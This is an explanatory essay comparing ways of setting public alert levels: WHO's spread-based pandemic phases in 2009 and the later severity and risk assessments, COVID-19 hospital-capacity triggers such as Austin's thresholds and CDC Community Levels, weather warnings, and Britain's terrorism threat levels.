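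The countries' plea was about proof of transmission. They discussed severity separately, in six regional teleconferences on 1 June, including whether to have a severity scale and whether it should be global or national. Some disliked the word "mild", so they also discussed a scale running from "moderate" through "aggravated" to "severe".

By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's senior influenza official, told reporters that phase 6 would mean the virus had spread further, not that people were getting sicker. He acknowledged that people would naturally expect a higher level to call for more concern. On 11 June the Emergency Committee unanimously advised phase 6, and Chan declared it. In the same statement, she assessed severity separately, saying she expected the pandemic to be "moderate", at least in its early days.

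When the review committee later questioned the experts by email, eight of the 15 members and one adviser replied. Some thought WHO had taken too long to declare phase 6, and none thought it had acted too soon. Applying the criterion evidently took more judgment than WHO had intended. Officials had to decide when an outbreak counted as sustained and how much proof they needed, and member states could press them to wait while they decided.

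### Why choose spread

The main reason for using spread is that officials can usually measure it sooner than severity. Between 29 April and 9 June, confirmed cases rose from 148 to 26,563, doubling about every five and a half days, though some of that growth came from more testing. At that rate, confirmed cases would have increased about 14-fold while officials waited three weeks for a reliable estimate of severity.

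Spread is also easier to compare between countries than the usual measures of severity. Early in the pandemic, Mexico and some other countries hospitalized every known patient to stop them infecting others. Some countries admitted all pregnant women with the disease. Others reported low admission rates because they had few hospital beds. A global index based on admissions would therefore have reflected hospital policies as much as the effects of the virus. Death counts were no easier to compare. On 29 April, Mexico reported seven deaths among 26 confirmed cases, while all 13 confirmed patients in Canada had mild illness.

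Replying to a proposal to declare pandemics by severity, Barnett (2011) argues in *Pandemic influenza and its definitional implications* that geography and virology are more workable criteria for a worldwide declaration. Barnett accepts that using severity has a psychological advantage, because people are more likely to protect themselves from a threat they believe is severe and relevant to them. The central argument for spread is that the same virus can be a serious emergency in one place and a minor one in another, because health systems differ, some populations are more vulnerable than others, and a pandemic can change course. Barnett concludes that countries and local authorities should use severity indices for their own decisions.

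WHO had reached a similar view before the pandemic. The United States had a five-category Pandemic Severity Index based on the share of patients who die, from under 0.1% to over 2%. In April 2008 experts at a WHO consultation raised the idea of a global version, but WHO decided that conditions varied too much between countries for a preset index to work. At another consultation the next month, experts worried that a scale from 1 to 10 would imply more precision than anyone could achieve. WHO instead promised an early assessment in words, on a three-point scale from mild to severe.

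In the same discussion as Barnett, Heath Kelly, an epidemiologist in Melbourne, defends using spread as the criterion because that is what "pandemic" means. A standard dictionary of epidemiology defines a pandemic as an epidemic that occurs worldwide or over a very wide area, crosses borders and usually affects many people. Kelly admits that ordinary winter flu fits this definition every year, but in an influenza pandemic, he argues, the virus spreads almost simultaneously around the world, including in places where flu is out of season. H1N1 spread in both hemispheres between April and September 2009, so Kelly considers it a classical pandemic that WHO declared several weeks late.

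This is a good answer to people who called the pandemic fake, but a weaker argument for basing an alert level on spread, because an accurate declaration can still be a poor guide to action. Kelly wants officials to assess severity early and adjust their precautions to it, but to keep that assessment out of the definition.

WHO first defended its alert on the grounds that the outbreak met the definition of a pandemic. Fukuda told reporters in April 2010 that WHO had never had "a moment's doubt" about this, according to CTV News. *Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010) reports that Chan conceded some people now thought the response excessive, but said critics would have accused WHO of failing to protect large numbers of people if the virus had become more lethal. An alert based on spread gives countries time to prepare, whereas one based on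 severity could not rise until a virus had already started to do more harm. However, Chan's argument would also apply to a virus that never became dangerous, so it can't show how strong the response to spread alone should be.

Spread is also hard to measure, because a virus can circulate for weeks before anyone identifies it. The phase 4 response was rapid containment, in which health workers would use quarantine and give antiviral drugs to people around the first outbreak. Planners estimated they would have at most three weeks to do this. When WHO declared phase 4, the virus had been infecting people for at least seven weeks, and WHO announced at the same time that containment was no longer feasible. WHO's network of influenza laboratories also had gaps, especially in Africa, so a new virus there might have gone unnoticed even longer.

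### Six phases, three sets of actions

The review committee found the phase structure "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses. In the table above, the six phases have only three sets of actions, one for phases 1 to 3, one for phase 4 and one for phases 5 and 6. In 2009 the phase 4 actions were already useless when phase 4 began. The move from phase 5 to phase 6 drew the most attention and later the most criticism, but it did not change the main actions that WHO recommended.

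WHO itself partly returned to normal when it declared phase 6, the highest phase. It had ended its acute emergency operation on 25 May, and it now handed the pandemic work back to its ordinary departments, disbanded its enlarged press team and stopped holding routine press conferences on the pandemic. WHO could not spare the staff indefinitely, but the committee considered the cut in communication "ill-advised". Journalists and the public had just heard that the danger was at its highest level, and they needed someone to explain what that meant.

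The committee also concluded that the phases leading up to a pandemic are more useful for planning than for managing an outbreak. A plan can assign staff and supplies to each phase, but a virus may not stay in one phase long enough for anyone to carry out that part of the plan, and in 2009 phase 4 lasted only two days.

Countries used the phases to organise their plans, describe the state of the world and decide when to act. WHO had encouraged this because, according to its planning guidance, it hoped phases would make each partner's measures more predictable. An internal WHO review of 119 national plans found that 68% followed the phases in the 2005 plan, and only about half of countries had identified triggers of their own. WHO kept six phases in 2009 because a different number would have meant rewriting many of those plans.

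No single global level could signal the right time to act for every country. Countries that H1N1 reached early thought the declarations came too late. Mexico, for example, had begun closing schools on 24 April, three days before phase 4. Countries reached later thought the declarations were premature, and some began responding to the global phase before they had any cases. Two days before WHO declared phase 6, well over half of its 193 member states had not reported a confirmed case.

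Fukuda admitted in 2010, as CTV News reported, that basing the phases on spread had caused confusion about severity, which remained "a very vexing issue". The committee nevertheless recommended keeping the definition of a pandemic based on spread. It also recommended measuring severity separately in every flu epidemic, so that officials would be practiced at it before the next pandemic, and using both spread and severity to make decisions. It suggested cutting the phases to perhaps three (baseline, alert and pandemic) and separating the global description from the decisions each country has to make. When WHO (2013) replaced the phases, it told countries to act on their own situation, because a global phase is only an "average" of conditions around the world.

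## Levels keyed to severity and expected harm

Under WHO's 2009 phases, a flu virus that killed one patient in 5,000 could reach the same level as one that killed one in 50. Critics of the swine flu alert saw this as a basic fault and wanted alert levels to reflect how much harm a disease does or is likely to do.

### Why a pandemic label might need severity

In *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (2011), Doshi argues that there is no reason to have separate pandemic plans if "pandemic" does not imply unusual severity. Governments already had programmes for seasonal flu, so they needed separate plans only if a pandemic called for a different response.

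Planners had assumed that a pandemic would be severe. WHO wrote in a 2005 document that large numbers of deaths would occur, and even the "best case" projections of the time were four to 30 times the usual number of deaths from seasonal flu. Klaus Stoehr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, later said that planning had always been based on a severe event. He said the move to phase 6 meant that WHO wanted governments to start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not".

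The estimates in WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017) show how much the one label covers.

| Pandemic | Share of patients who died | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 2–3% | 20–50 million |
| 1957–58 | under 0.2% | 1–4 million |
| 1968–69 | under 0.2% | 1–4 million |
| 2009–10 | 0.02% | 100,000–400,000 |

Doshi also objects to classifying flu as "pandemic" or "seasonal" by the genes of the virus, because the harm from epidemics varies continuously. Doshi argues that worst cases are rare and that when one comes, few people will need convincing that it is urgent. This last claim is the weakest, because by the time a severe epidemic is obvious to everyone, much of the harm is already on its way, and an alert is meant to make people act earlier.

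The political version of the complaint came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, Flynn (2010) describes "sleeping contracts" that several governments had signed with vaccine makers. These took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, whether it was mild or severe. The Assembly endorsed the report in June 2010, and its news service reported that members had found "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the pandemic's seriousness (PACE, 2010).

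Flynn asked why WHO kept its highest alert level once the illness looked milder than expected. Keiji Fukuda replied for WHO that a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine was better than a severe one with too little. This is a reasonable defence of ordering vaccine early, but a poorer one of an alert that gave governments no lower level to move to when better evidence arrived.

Bonneux and Van Damme, two public health researchers who responded to Doshi, went much further and argued for fewer pandemic plans and definitions of any kind, mainly because "if resources buy lives, wasting resources wastes lives". They wanted health services to build general capacity to detect and treat disease instead, then adapt to the virulence they observe. They also wanted generalists to decide how to spend the money, arguing that flu experts have an interest in making flu look important.

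They also saw no reason to expect a future pandemic to be worse than the "mild" ones of 1957 and 1968, each of which killed at least a million people by WHO's estimate. COVID-19 killed more people than either. But because it was not influenza, it also somewhat supported their argument for building general capacity rather than planning for one disease.

### The altered web page

Much of the argument in 2010 was about one sentence on WHO's pandemic preparedness page. Since at least February 2003, WHO had opened the page by saying that a flu pandemic causes epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". It removed those words on 4 May 2009, after a CNN reporter asked about them and just over five weeks before it declared phase 6. In the new text, WHO stated that pandemics could be mild or severe. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and former member of the Assembly,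 told a hearing in January 2010 that WHO could declare the pandemic only because it had changed the definition.

WHO replied that the sentence was a description and had never been part of the formal definition. Doshi concludes that both sides were partly right. WHO was right that the sentence had played no part in the declaration, which depended on the criteria for phase 6, and the 2005 version of those criteria had not required severe illness either. Doshi adds that WHO had issued guidelines for ten years without writing a formal definition of pandemic influenza, so it had none to change.

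The critics were right that the sentence mattered. WHO told the press that it had been on the website "for some months", but it had headed the page for more than six years and agreed with WHO's policy documents. The critics were also right that WHO had changed its criteria that spring, when it stopped requiring a new subtype of virus. But Flynn treats the two changes as one, dating the new phases to May, although WHO had posted them on 25 April, and describing them as the point at which WHO dropped severity.

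Deleting the sentence made the web page consistent with the phases, but it did not help governments that had spent years preparing for the kind of pandemic the sentence described.

### Ten ratings instead of one level

One way to include severity is to replace the single level with separate ratings. *Planning for uncertainty* (Nicoll, 2011) describes how the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, did this. Nicoll, who worked on the agency's influenza programme, argues that words such as "mild" and "moderate" hide too much. The "mild" pandemic of 2009, for example, was severe for many intensive care units. The agency therefore rates each of ten matters as red (the evidence justifies action), amber (precautions may be needed) or green (there is no case for a change).

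| Category | 2009 pandemic | Seasonal flu, December 2010 | Advice for 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal measures | Amber | Amber | Encourage hygiene and early self-isolation |
| Primary care | Amber | Amber | Consider back-up plans |
| Immunisation | Red | Red | Vaccinate people at high risk |
| Antiviral resistance | Green | Green | No change of policy |
| Public health measures | Green | Green | Don't close schools in advance |
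| Hospital care | Red | Red | Expand intensive care and children's wards |
| Special groups | Red | Red | Protect pregnant women and others at high risk |
| Social care | Green | Green | No need for support plans |
| Other critical services | Green | Green | No need for support plans |
| Special features | Red | Amber | Note rapid deaths among some healthy young people |

A single level would have had to average these ratings. A high level might have triggered school closures as well as the opening of intensive care beds, though only the beds were justified.

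The pandemic and the next winter's flu differ in only one of the table's ten rows. Some resemblance is expected, because the 2009 virus was circulating as a seasonal strain by that winter. Even so, the table supports Doshi's complaint that the distinction between pandemic and seasonal flu was a poor guide to what health services should do.

The matrix is also practical early in an epidemic, when officials rarely have accurate figures for transmission or deaths but soon hear whether clinics and hospitals are struggling. In 2009, reports of mostly mild illness in New York and Melbourne helped the agency judge what response would be proportionate in Europe. Seasonal flu also tends to cross Europe from west to east, which gives countries farther east some warning.

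The matrix cannot trigger a response. The agency's mandate is to offer information and options, and Nicoll writes that the matrix "cannot prescribe actions", partly because one country can cope with an epidemic that would strain another. Each government has to decide how to interpret a result of four reds, two ambers and four greens.

### Risk assessment at WHO

In 2013, WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. Medical Xpress' *WHO simplifies pandemic alert system after criticism* (2013) reported that WHO had redefined a pandemic to put more emphasis on risk than on spread alone.

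The guidance itself is more ambiguous. WHO still defines the pandemic phase as the period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype, which brings back the requirement it had dropped in 2009. The phases are supposed to take account of the disease the virus causes, but WHO sets no severity threshold for any phase.

A separate risk assessment covers severity, and WHO urges every country to make its own. Officials first examine the hazard, meaning the virus and the illness it causes. They then work out who has been or will be exposed and how susceptible those people are. Finally, they consider the context, including the country's health services, its economy and whether people would accept restrictions. From these they estimate how likely serious consequences are and how large they would be.

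WHO no longer ties national action to the global phases. However, it acknowledged in 2013 that a formal declaration of a pandemic, which is separate from the phases, may still bring legal or commercial agreements into effect. A country with such an agreement would still be bound by a global decision, although the Director-General would now base that decision on a risk assessment.

In March 2017, WHO added a way of measuring severity, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA). WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA* describes its four indicators: how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, how much illness and death it causes in the population, and how far it strains health services. Countries compare each indicator with earlier years. For example, if weekly hospital admissions for flu peaked between 300 and 600 in past winters, a peak of 900 would put the current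 epidemic in a high category.

Countries can use the assessment every winter, so officials learn to use it before an emergency. *PISA*, an account by WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), describes weekly and end-of-season assessments. The 2024 update added lessons from COVID-19, including the need to monitor hospital capacity.

A comparison with past winters requires good records of them, and it measures harm that has already begun. Early in a pandemic, the second edition of WHO's guide *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)* also relies on field investigations, special studies and modelling.

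### The "pandemic emergency"

WHO's member states have since created a new top level that does include harm. On 1 June 2024, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, countries agreed to add a "pandemic emergency" to the regulations, which are the binding international rules on outbreaks. It sits above the existing Public Health Emergency of International Concern, and a disease must qualify for that first. It must also be communicable and meet four further conditions:

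- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The words "at high risk" base this level on expected harm. WHO can act before hospitals fill up, but it has to predict that they will. No condition refers to the share of patients who die. A disease that kills many of the people it infects but spreads slowly would fail the first condition, and one that spreads everywhere but causes little disruption to hospitals or economies would fail the second and third.

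The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, as MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reported. Such amendments bind countries automatically unless they object in time. The United States objected in July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025).

In May 2026 WHO decided against applying the new level to an Ebola epidemic. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, the Director-General determined that the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency, and the Emergency Committee agreed two days later. China Daily (2026) reports that WHO rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally. Ebola kills a large share of its patients, so the decision illustrates that the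 new level does not depend on severity alone.

It is less clear how WHO would have classified swine flu. By June 2009 the virus had spread widely enough, but WHO expected a moderate pandemic, and meeting the other conditions would have depended on whether experts saw a high risk of overwhelmed hospitals. The experts might well have stopped at the lower level, and they might also have repeated the 2009 argument, this time over the meaning of "high risk".

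### Weather warnings by likelihood and impact

Since 2011 the UK's Met Office has based its severe weather warnings on a grid of likelihood against impact, the two parts of expected harm. Each is graded in four steps, from very low to high. The position on the grid determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red, and only high likelihood combined with high impact produces red.

Suppose that on Monday forecasters run 50 simulations of the week's weather, and in three of them heavy snow reaches Manchester during Thursday's rush hour. The snow would trap drivers overnight and cut off power. The impact is high but the likelihood is very low, and the warning for that cell of the grid is yellow. If 45 of the 50 simulations show the same snow by Wednesday, the likelihood becomes high and the warning turns red, even though the predicted snowfall has not increased.

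A yellow warning can also mean that minor disruption, such as slow traffic on icy side roads, is almost certain. A driver might reasonably set off in those conditions but cancel a long journey in the Manchester case. The Met Office therefore publishes the marked grid with each warning to show which kind of yellow it is.

Impact also depends on the place. Ten centimetres of snow might justify a higher warning in London than in the Scottish Highlands, where councils have more ploughs and drivers have more practice. Impact-based warnings are designed to account for such differences, which hurricane categories deliberately ignore. Experiments can test whether people act differently on warnings about impact.

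### The cost of forecasting harm

Weather services can check their forecasts within days and learn from thousands of them, while health officials have had only four flu pandemics to learn from in a little over a century. Mara (2010) reported in *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* that Fukuda told critics WHO had always considered severity important, but that it was hard to define and even harder to measure quickly.

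The figures from 2009 support his claim. Mexico's early count of deaths and confirmed cases implied a fatality rate of 27%, more than a thousand times WHO's later estimate of 0.02% for the pandemic. The first rate falls in the highest category of the American severity index and the second in the lowest.

Doctors test the sickest patients first, which makes early death rates too high. This is why nobody seriously believed that swine flu killed a quarter of its victims. The delay between diagnosis and death has the opposite effect. If cases double every week and deaths come two weeks after diagnosis, today's deaths come from a group of patients only a quarter the size of today's total. Dividing deaths by current cases then gives a quarter of the true death rate. Officials have to correct for both errors without yet knowing how large either one is.

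Any mistake passes straight into the forecast. A simple estimate of expected deaths is

$$D = N \times a \times f$$

where N is the population, a the share who fall ill and f the share of those who die. In a country of 60 million where 30% fall ill, a fatality rate of 0.02% means 3,600 deaths, while a rate of 2% means 360,000. An alert level based on this calculation can be no more certain than f.

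Even in hindsight, severity takes time to establish. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from swine flu, and WHO's later estimates, which include untested people, are roughly five to 20 times higher. The critics of 2010 judged the harm before anyone had a good count of it. Nick Phin, who discussed the British experience alongside Nicoll, concluded that we can apply terms such as severity with certainty only in hindsight.

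Expected harm also depends on how people respond. If a government vaccinates early and expands its hospitals, the forecast improves and the level should fall, but lowering it might persuade people that the precautions are unnecessary. Forecasters can avoid this by rating the harm that would occur without any special response. But if the response then prevents that harm, nobody can check whether the level was right.

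## Levels keyed to the capacity to cope: hospital triggers in COVID-19

During COVID-19, many governments based alert levels at least partly on how many patients their hospitals could treat properly. Hospitals can usually say what that limit is even early in an epidemic, when nobody knows how many people will die. These alert levels rise as demand approaches the limit, whatever the virus's fatality rate turns out to be.

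### The case for counting beds

An alert level keyed to hospital capacity has an explicit purpose. Austin, Texas, a metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people, began building its alert system in the spring of 2020, when American politicians were fighting over restrictions. According to *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021), people still broadly agreed on preventing the kind of crisis that hospitals in Italy and New York had just gone through. City leaders therefore chose two goals, to keep hospitals within capacity and to keep strict measures as short as possible, which meant that people who objected to a closure could still see its purpose.

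Hospital figures also depend less on how much testing a place does. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Austin reported just under 25% of its infections in March 2020 and a peak of 70% that December. A thousand reported cases would therefore have meant about 4,000 infections in March but about 1,400 in December. The number of patients in intensive care also correlated more strongly with new hospital admissions six days earlier (0.94) than with reported cases (0.68 at best).

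Planners can also work out a threshold from the number of beds. If a is the number of admissions a day, d the average stay in days and s the share of patients who are in intensive care at any time, the number of intensive care beds in use settles at

$$B = a \times d \times s$$

In the summer of 2020, Austin's hospitals estimated they had 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care. About 30% of their COVID-19 patients were in intensive care, so the intensive care beds would fill at about 1,100 patients, well before the other beds. If the average patient stayed eight days (a figure chosen for illustration), a steady 138 COVID-19 admissions a day would fill the intensive care beds.

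The threshold must be well below that figure because restrictions take time to work. *A hospital demand and capacity intervention approach for COVID-19 in the UK* (2020) calculates the highest safe threshold, as a percentage of hospital capacity, for different rates of spread.

### How Austin set its thresholds

An early version of the Austin model had only two settings. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, assumed the city would be either in lockdown, with transmission 90% below its original rate, or relaxed, with transmission 40% below it. The trigger was the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. They simulated the epidemic 300 times with random variation, considered only thresholds that kept the risk of running out of hospital beds to 1% or less, and chose the ones that needed the fewest days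 of lockdown.

The best thresholds were 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 a day after that. The second could be higher, presumably because many more people would be immune by then. With these thresholds, the city's lockdowns were expected to total 135 days by September 2021. An arbitrary threshold of 50 would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

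Deaths can be high even when hospitals stay within capacity. Duque and colleagues projected about 2,900 deaths with the optimised thresholds, compared with 81 if the city stayed in lockdown throughout. They projected almost the same number, 2,957, with no further lockdowns, but that figure excludes deaths from inadequate care, and about 23,000 patients would have been unable to get critical care. A city that uses this trigger accepts as many infections as its hospitals can handle, and Duque and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design it to minimise deaths.

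The thresholds also depend on how much precautions reduce transmission to high-risk residents. The model assumed a 95% reduction. If the reduction was only 80%, the best thresholds fell to 30 and 110, and the expected time in lockdown rose to 346 days.

Yang and colleagues extended the model to four stages (blue, yellow, orange and red), although the city's own chart had five. They penalized each day in a stage ten times as heavily as a day in the stage below, so the model used red only in emergencies. The best thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. They then compared these thresholds with four other policies in 300 new simulations of the year from October 2020.

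| Policy | Red begins at | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's rules | 60% of intensive care beds filled by COVID-19 patients | 39 | 38% |
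| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The policy based on France's rules did worse than the optimised one on both counts. By the time COVID-19 patients fill 60% of intensive care beds, many of the people who will need the remaining beds are already infected. The third policy failed because it protected the wrong capacity. The Harvard policy never ran out of beds, but it kept the city in red three times as long as necessary. The comparison favours the optimised thresholds, however, because Yang and colleagues designed and tested them on the same model of Austin.

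### The winter of 2020–21

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. In the illustration above, that would lower the bearable flow from 138 admissions a day to 83. Yang and colleagues recalculated and found that the orange and red levels should begin earlier. The city feared that announcing the change immediately would undermine public trust, so it waited until admissions began to rise.

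Austin declared its highest stage on 23 December. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January, ten below the limit.

The city narrowly met its first goal. The alert system's contribution is harder to determine, because a Texas order restricting restaurants and elective surgery took effect in the area on 10 January, and some people would have become more careful without any declaration. The highest stage lasted 48 days, compared with a median of 14 in the simulations, which had assumed 331 beds. By March 2021 Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, less than half the statewide rate, although Texas counties differ in many ways besides their alert systems.

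Duque and colleagues wrote that the thresholds were meant to "guide rather than dictate policy". For example, city leaders could delay a lockdown if an outbreak in one nursing home pushed admissions above the threshold.

### Community Levels

National systems in the UK, New Zealand and elsewhere also used hospital data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had rated counties since 2020 by reported cases and the share of tests that were positive. On 25 February 2022 it introduced COVID-19 Community Levels, which depended mainly on hospital data.

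| New cases per 100,000 people in a week | Hospital measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | New admissions per 100,000 people in a week | Under 10 | 10–19.9 | 20 or more |
| Under 200 | Share of staffed beds with COVID-19 patients | Under 10% | 10–14.9% | 15% or more |
| 200 or more | New admissions per 100,000 people in a week | Never | Under 10 | 10 or more |
| 200 or more | Share of staffed beds with COVID-19 patients | Never | Under 10% | 10% or more |

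The worse of the two hospital measures determines the level. A county with 150 cases and 12 admissions per 100,000 people, and COVID-19 patients in 6% of its beds, would be at the medium level. If cases rose to 210 and the hospital figures stayed the same, it would move to the high level, where CDC recommended masks indoors for everyone. Healthcare Purchasing News' *CDC updates indoor mask mandates* (2022) reported that the new system would allow about 70% of Americans to take their masks off indoors.

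CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) justifies the change on the grounds that the spread of immunity had made infections a poorer guide to serious illness. CDC rejected test positivity because so many people were testing at home, and wastewater because monitoring did not cover the whole country. It also compared pairs of counties at different levels to see how often the county at the higher level had the worse outcome three weeks later. In early tests, the new levels ranked the counties correctly 71–80% of the time for hospital outcomes, compared with 65–69% for the old levels and 50% for guessing. The gain for deaths was small, from 60–61% to 63–65%.

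The hospital measures had their own problems. Many hospitals tested all their patients, so COVID-19 admissions included infected people who had come in for something else. CDC counted them because they still needed isolation. The bed measure also included overflow beds, so it could fall as a hospital came under more strain. A hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients in 1,000 beds is at 10%, but opening 100 more beds in its corridors lowers the figure to 9%.

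Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, object that CDC did not choose its thresholds to match any particular death rate and never stated how it weighed false alarms against missed ones. They propose that an area count as high risk when the probability of high mortality in three weeks exceeds

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + w}$$

where w is the cost of a missed alarm divided by the cost of a false one. If a missed alarm is twice as bad, officials should act at a probability of one third. If it is half as bad, they should wait for two thirds.

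Bilinski and colleagues also found that fixed thresholds become less accurate over time. A threshold of five weekly admissions per 100,000 people predicted high mortality in states with over 90% accuracy at its best, but with less than 50% accuracy in mid-2022, when the same number of admissions led to fewer deaths. They propose recalculating the threshold every week from recent data. In the first nine months of 2022, this would have classified states correctly 77–83% of the time, compared with 45–68% for the fixed thresholds they had fitted to 2021. But people would have to accept a threshold that keeps changing, and Austin was nervous about announcing even one change.

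In *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels*, Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues (2022) applied the definitions to two years of data and found that about a quarter of counties changed level from one week to the next. Only 30% of counties at medium stayed there for three weeks. Lowering the bed threshold for medium from 10% to 5% raised that share to 45%.

Critics also objected to what the levels left out. *People's External Review of the CDC* (2023), by People's CDC, a group that wanted stronger precautions, argues that the agency's misleading messages left most people unaware when transmission was high. CDC did warn that a low level did not mean the virus had stopped circulating. But someone with a weak immune system needs to know the chance of meeting an infected person, and the number of empty hospital beds is a poor measure of that. In 2023 CDC replaced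 the Community Levels with levels based on hospital admissions alone.

### The cost of delay

The main weakness of a hospital trigger is delay. Suppose that a city acts when admissions reach 20 a day, that admissions double every week, and that people enter hospital 10 days after infection. Even if all transmission stops on the day of the trigger, admissions keep rising for 10 days, to

$$20 \times 2^{10/7} \approx 54$$

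A seven-day average adds to the delay. When the average reaches 20, the latest daily figure is already about 26, and the peak becomes 71. Real restrictions don't stop all transmission either. Yang and colleagues estimated that in Austin's red stage each infected person would still infect about one other if nobody was immune. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand, Central Texas*, which informed Austin's first stay-home order, projected that a two-week delay would leave the city short of intensive care beds.

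The city can make up the lost time by lowering its threshold. To keep the peak at 20 a day, it would have to act at 7.4 a day, or 52 a week. But a city with 38 ordinary admissions a week would then cross the threshold if one nursing home sent in 15 patients, even if the virus was not spreading anywhere else. In Austin's two-setting model, cutting the threshold from 80 to 50 would gain just under five days if admissions doubled weekly, but it led to those 150 or more extra days of lockdown.

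An earlier signal might do better. If it runs E days ahead of admissions, the peak becomes

$$20 \times 2^{(10-E)/7}$$

A lead of 10 days would hold the peak at 20, and a lead of four days would hold it at 36. People shed the virus into sewage before they are ill enough for hospital, so wastewater is the obvious candidate for an early signal, but its lead varies. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* summarises research that found a lead of 10 to 14 days in the Canadian cities of Ottawa and Hamilton before mass vaccination, and only three to four days afterwards. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* found an average lead of 4.25 days.

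Officials also need time to tell a real rise from noise. In *Rapid identification of COVID wastewater surges in the absence of case data*, Verhoeve, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used nearly four years of daily samples from one treatment plant to test rules for spotting a surge. The best rule used two samples a week and took 10.6 days on average to spot one, which would use up most or all of the lead. It also missed the first Omicron wave. Rules based on six samples a week took under four days but matched the actual surges much less well.

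False alarms are common too. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* found that trends in New York State sewage identified 56% of the trends in hospital admissions. Among changes of at least 10%, 58% of the signals were correct. If a city imposed two weeks of restrictions after each such signal, ten signals would lead to about eight weeks of needless restrictions.

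Under Bilinski and colleagues' rule, a signal that is right 58% of the time justifies any action for which a missed alarm is at least 0.72 times as bad as a false one. Handing out free tests or calling in extra nurses would easily meet that threshold, but closing every restaurant in the city might not.

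## Levels set by expert judgement: terrorism threat levels and military readiness

Analysts or commanders set Britain's terrorism threat level and the American military's readiness level by weighing the evidence. Neither level has a published numerical threshold, partly because terrorists and foreign governments, unlike hurricanes and viruses, can read officials' plans.

### The case for judgement

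If British police announced that they would raise the threat level whenever they knew of 20 people in contact with a terrorist group abroad, the group could keep its contacts below 20 until it was ready to attack. It could also put the country on alert by getting 20 sympathisers to send it meaningless messages. These are good reasons not to publish a threshold, but the police could still use one and keep it secret.

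The argument for judgement itself is that intelligence is hard to count. Say that analysts put the chance of an attack in an ordinary week at one in 50, and that an informant then warns of a plot. If this informant gives a warning before 60% of real attacks and also in 3% of quiet weeks, the chance that an attack is coming is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 29\%$$

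If the informant gives false warnings in 20% of quiet weeks, the chance is only about 6%. Each case involves one report, so a rule that counted reports would treat them alike. Officials could set a threshold for the final probability, but somebody who knows the informant would still have to estimate the figures used to calculate it.

Analysts also have to consider several factors together, which ProtectUK, the British police's security advice service, lists as the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities, their intentions and the timescale. Britain is in little danger from a skilled bomb-maker who doesn't want to attack it, or from someone who wants to attack but has no weapon. If officials scored capability and intent out of ten and added them up, a bomb-maker with ten for capability and zero for intent would get the same total as a group with five for each, although only the group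 is likely to attack.

### Threat and response in Britain

The British threat level describes how likely a terrorist attack is. The definitions below come from the government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies*. The last column gives the level of protective security that police guidance has traditionally paired with each threat level.

| Threat level | Meaning | Usual response level |
|---|---|---|
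| Low | An attack is highly unlikely | Normal |
| Moderate | An attack is possible but not likely | Normal |
| Substantial | An attack is likely | Heightened |
| Severe | An attack is highly likely | Heightened |
| Critical | An attack is highly likely in the near future | Exceptional |

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) sets the UK's national terrorism threat level. According to Black Country Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*, JTAC is based at the London headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service, and has staff from 16 departments and agencies. MI5's page *Countering terrorism* describes JTAC's assessment as independent. MI5 sets a separate level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism "independently of Ministers", according to its page *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland*.

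In Britain, the Home Secretary only announces changes to the threat level, which is set independently of ministers. If ministers set it, opponents could accuse them of raising it to win support for new police powers. Under the American colour code, a cabinet member did set the level.

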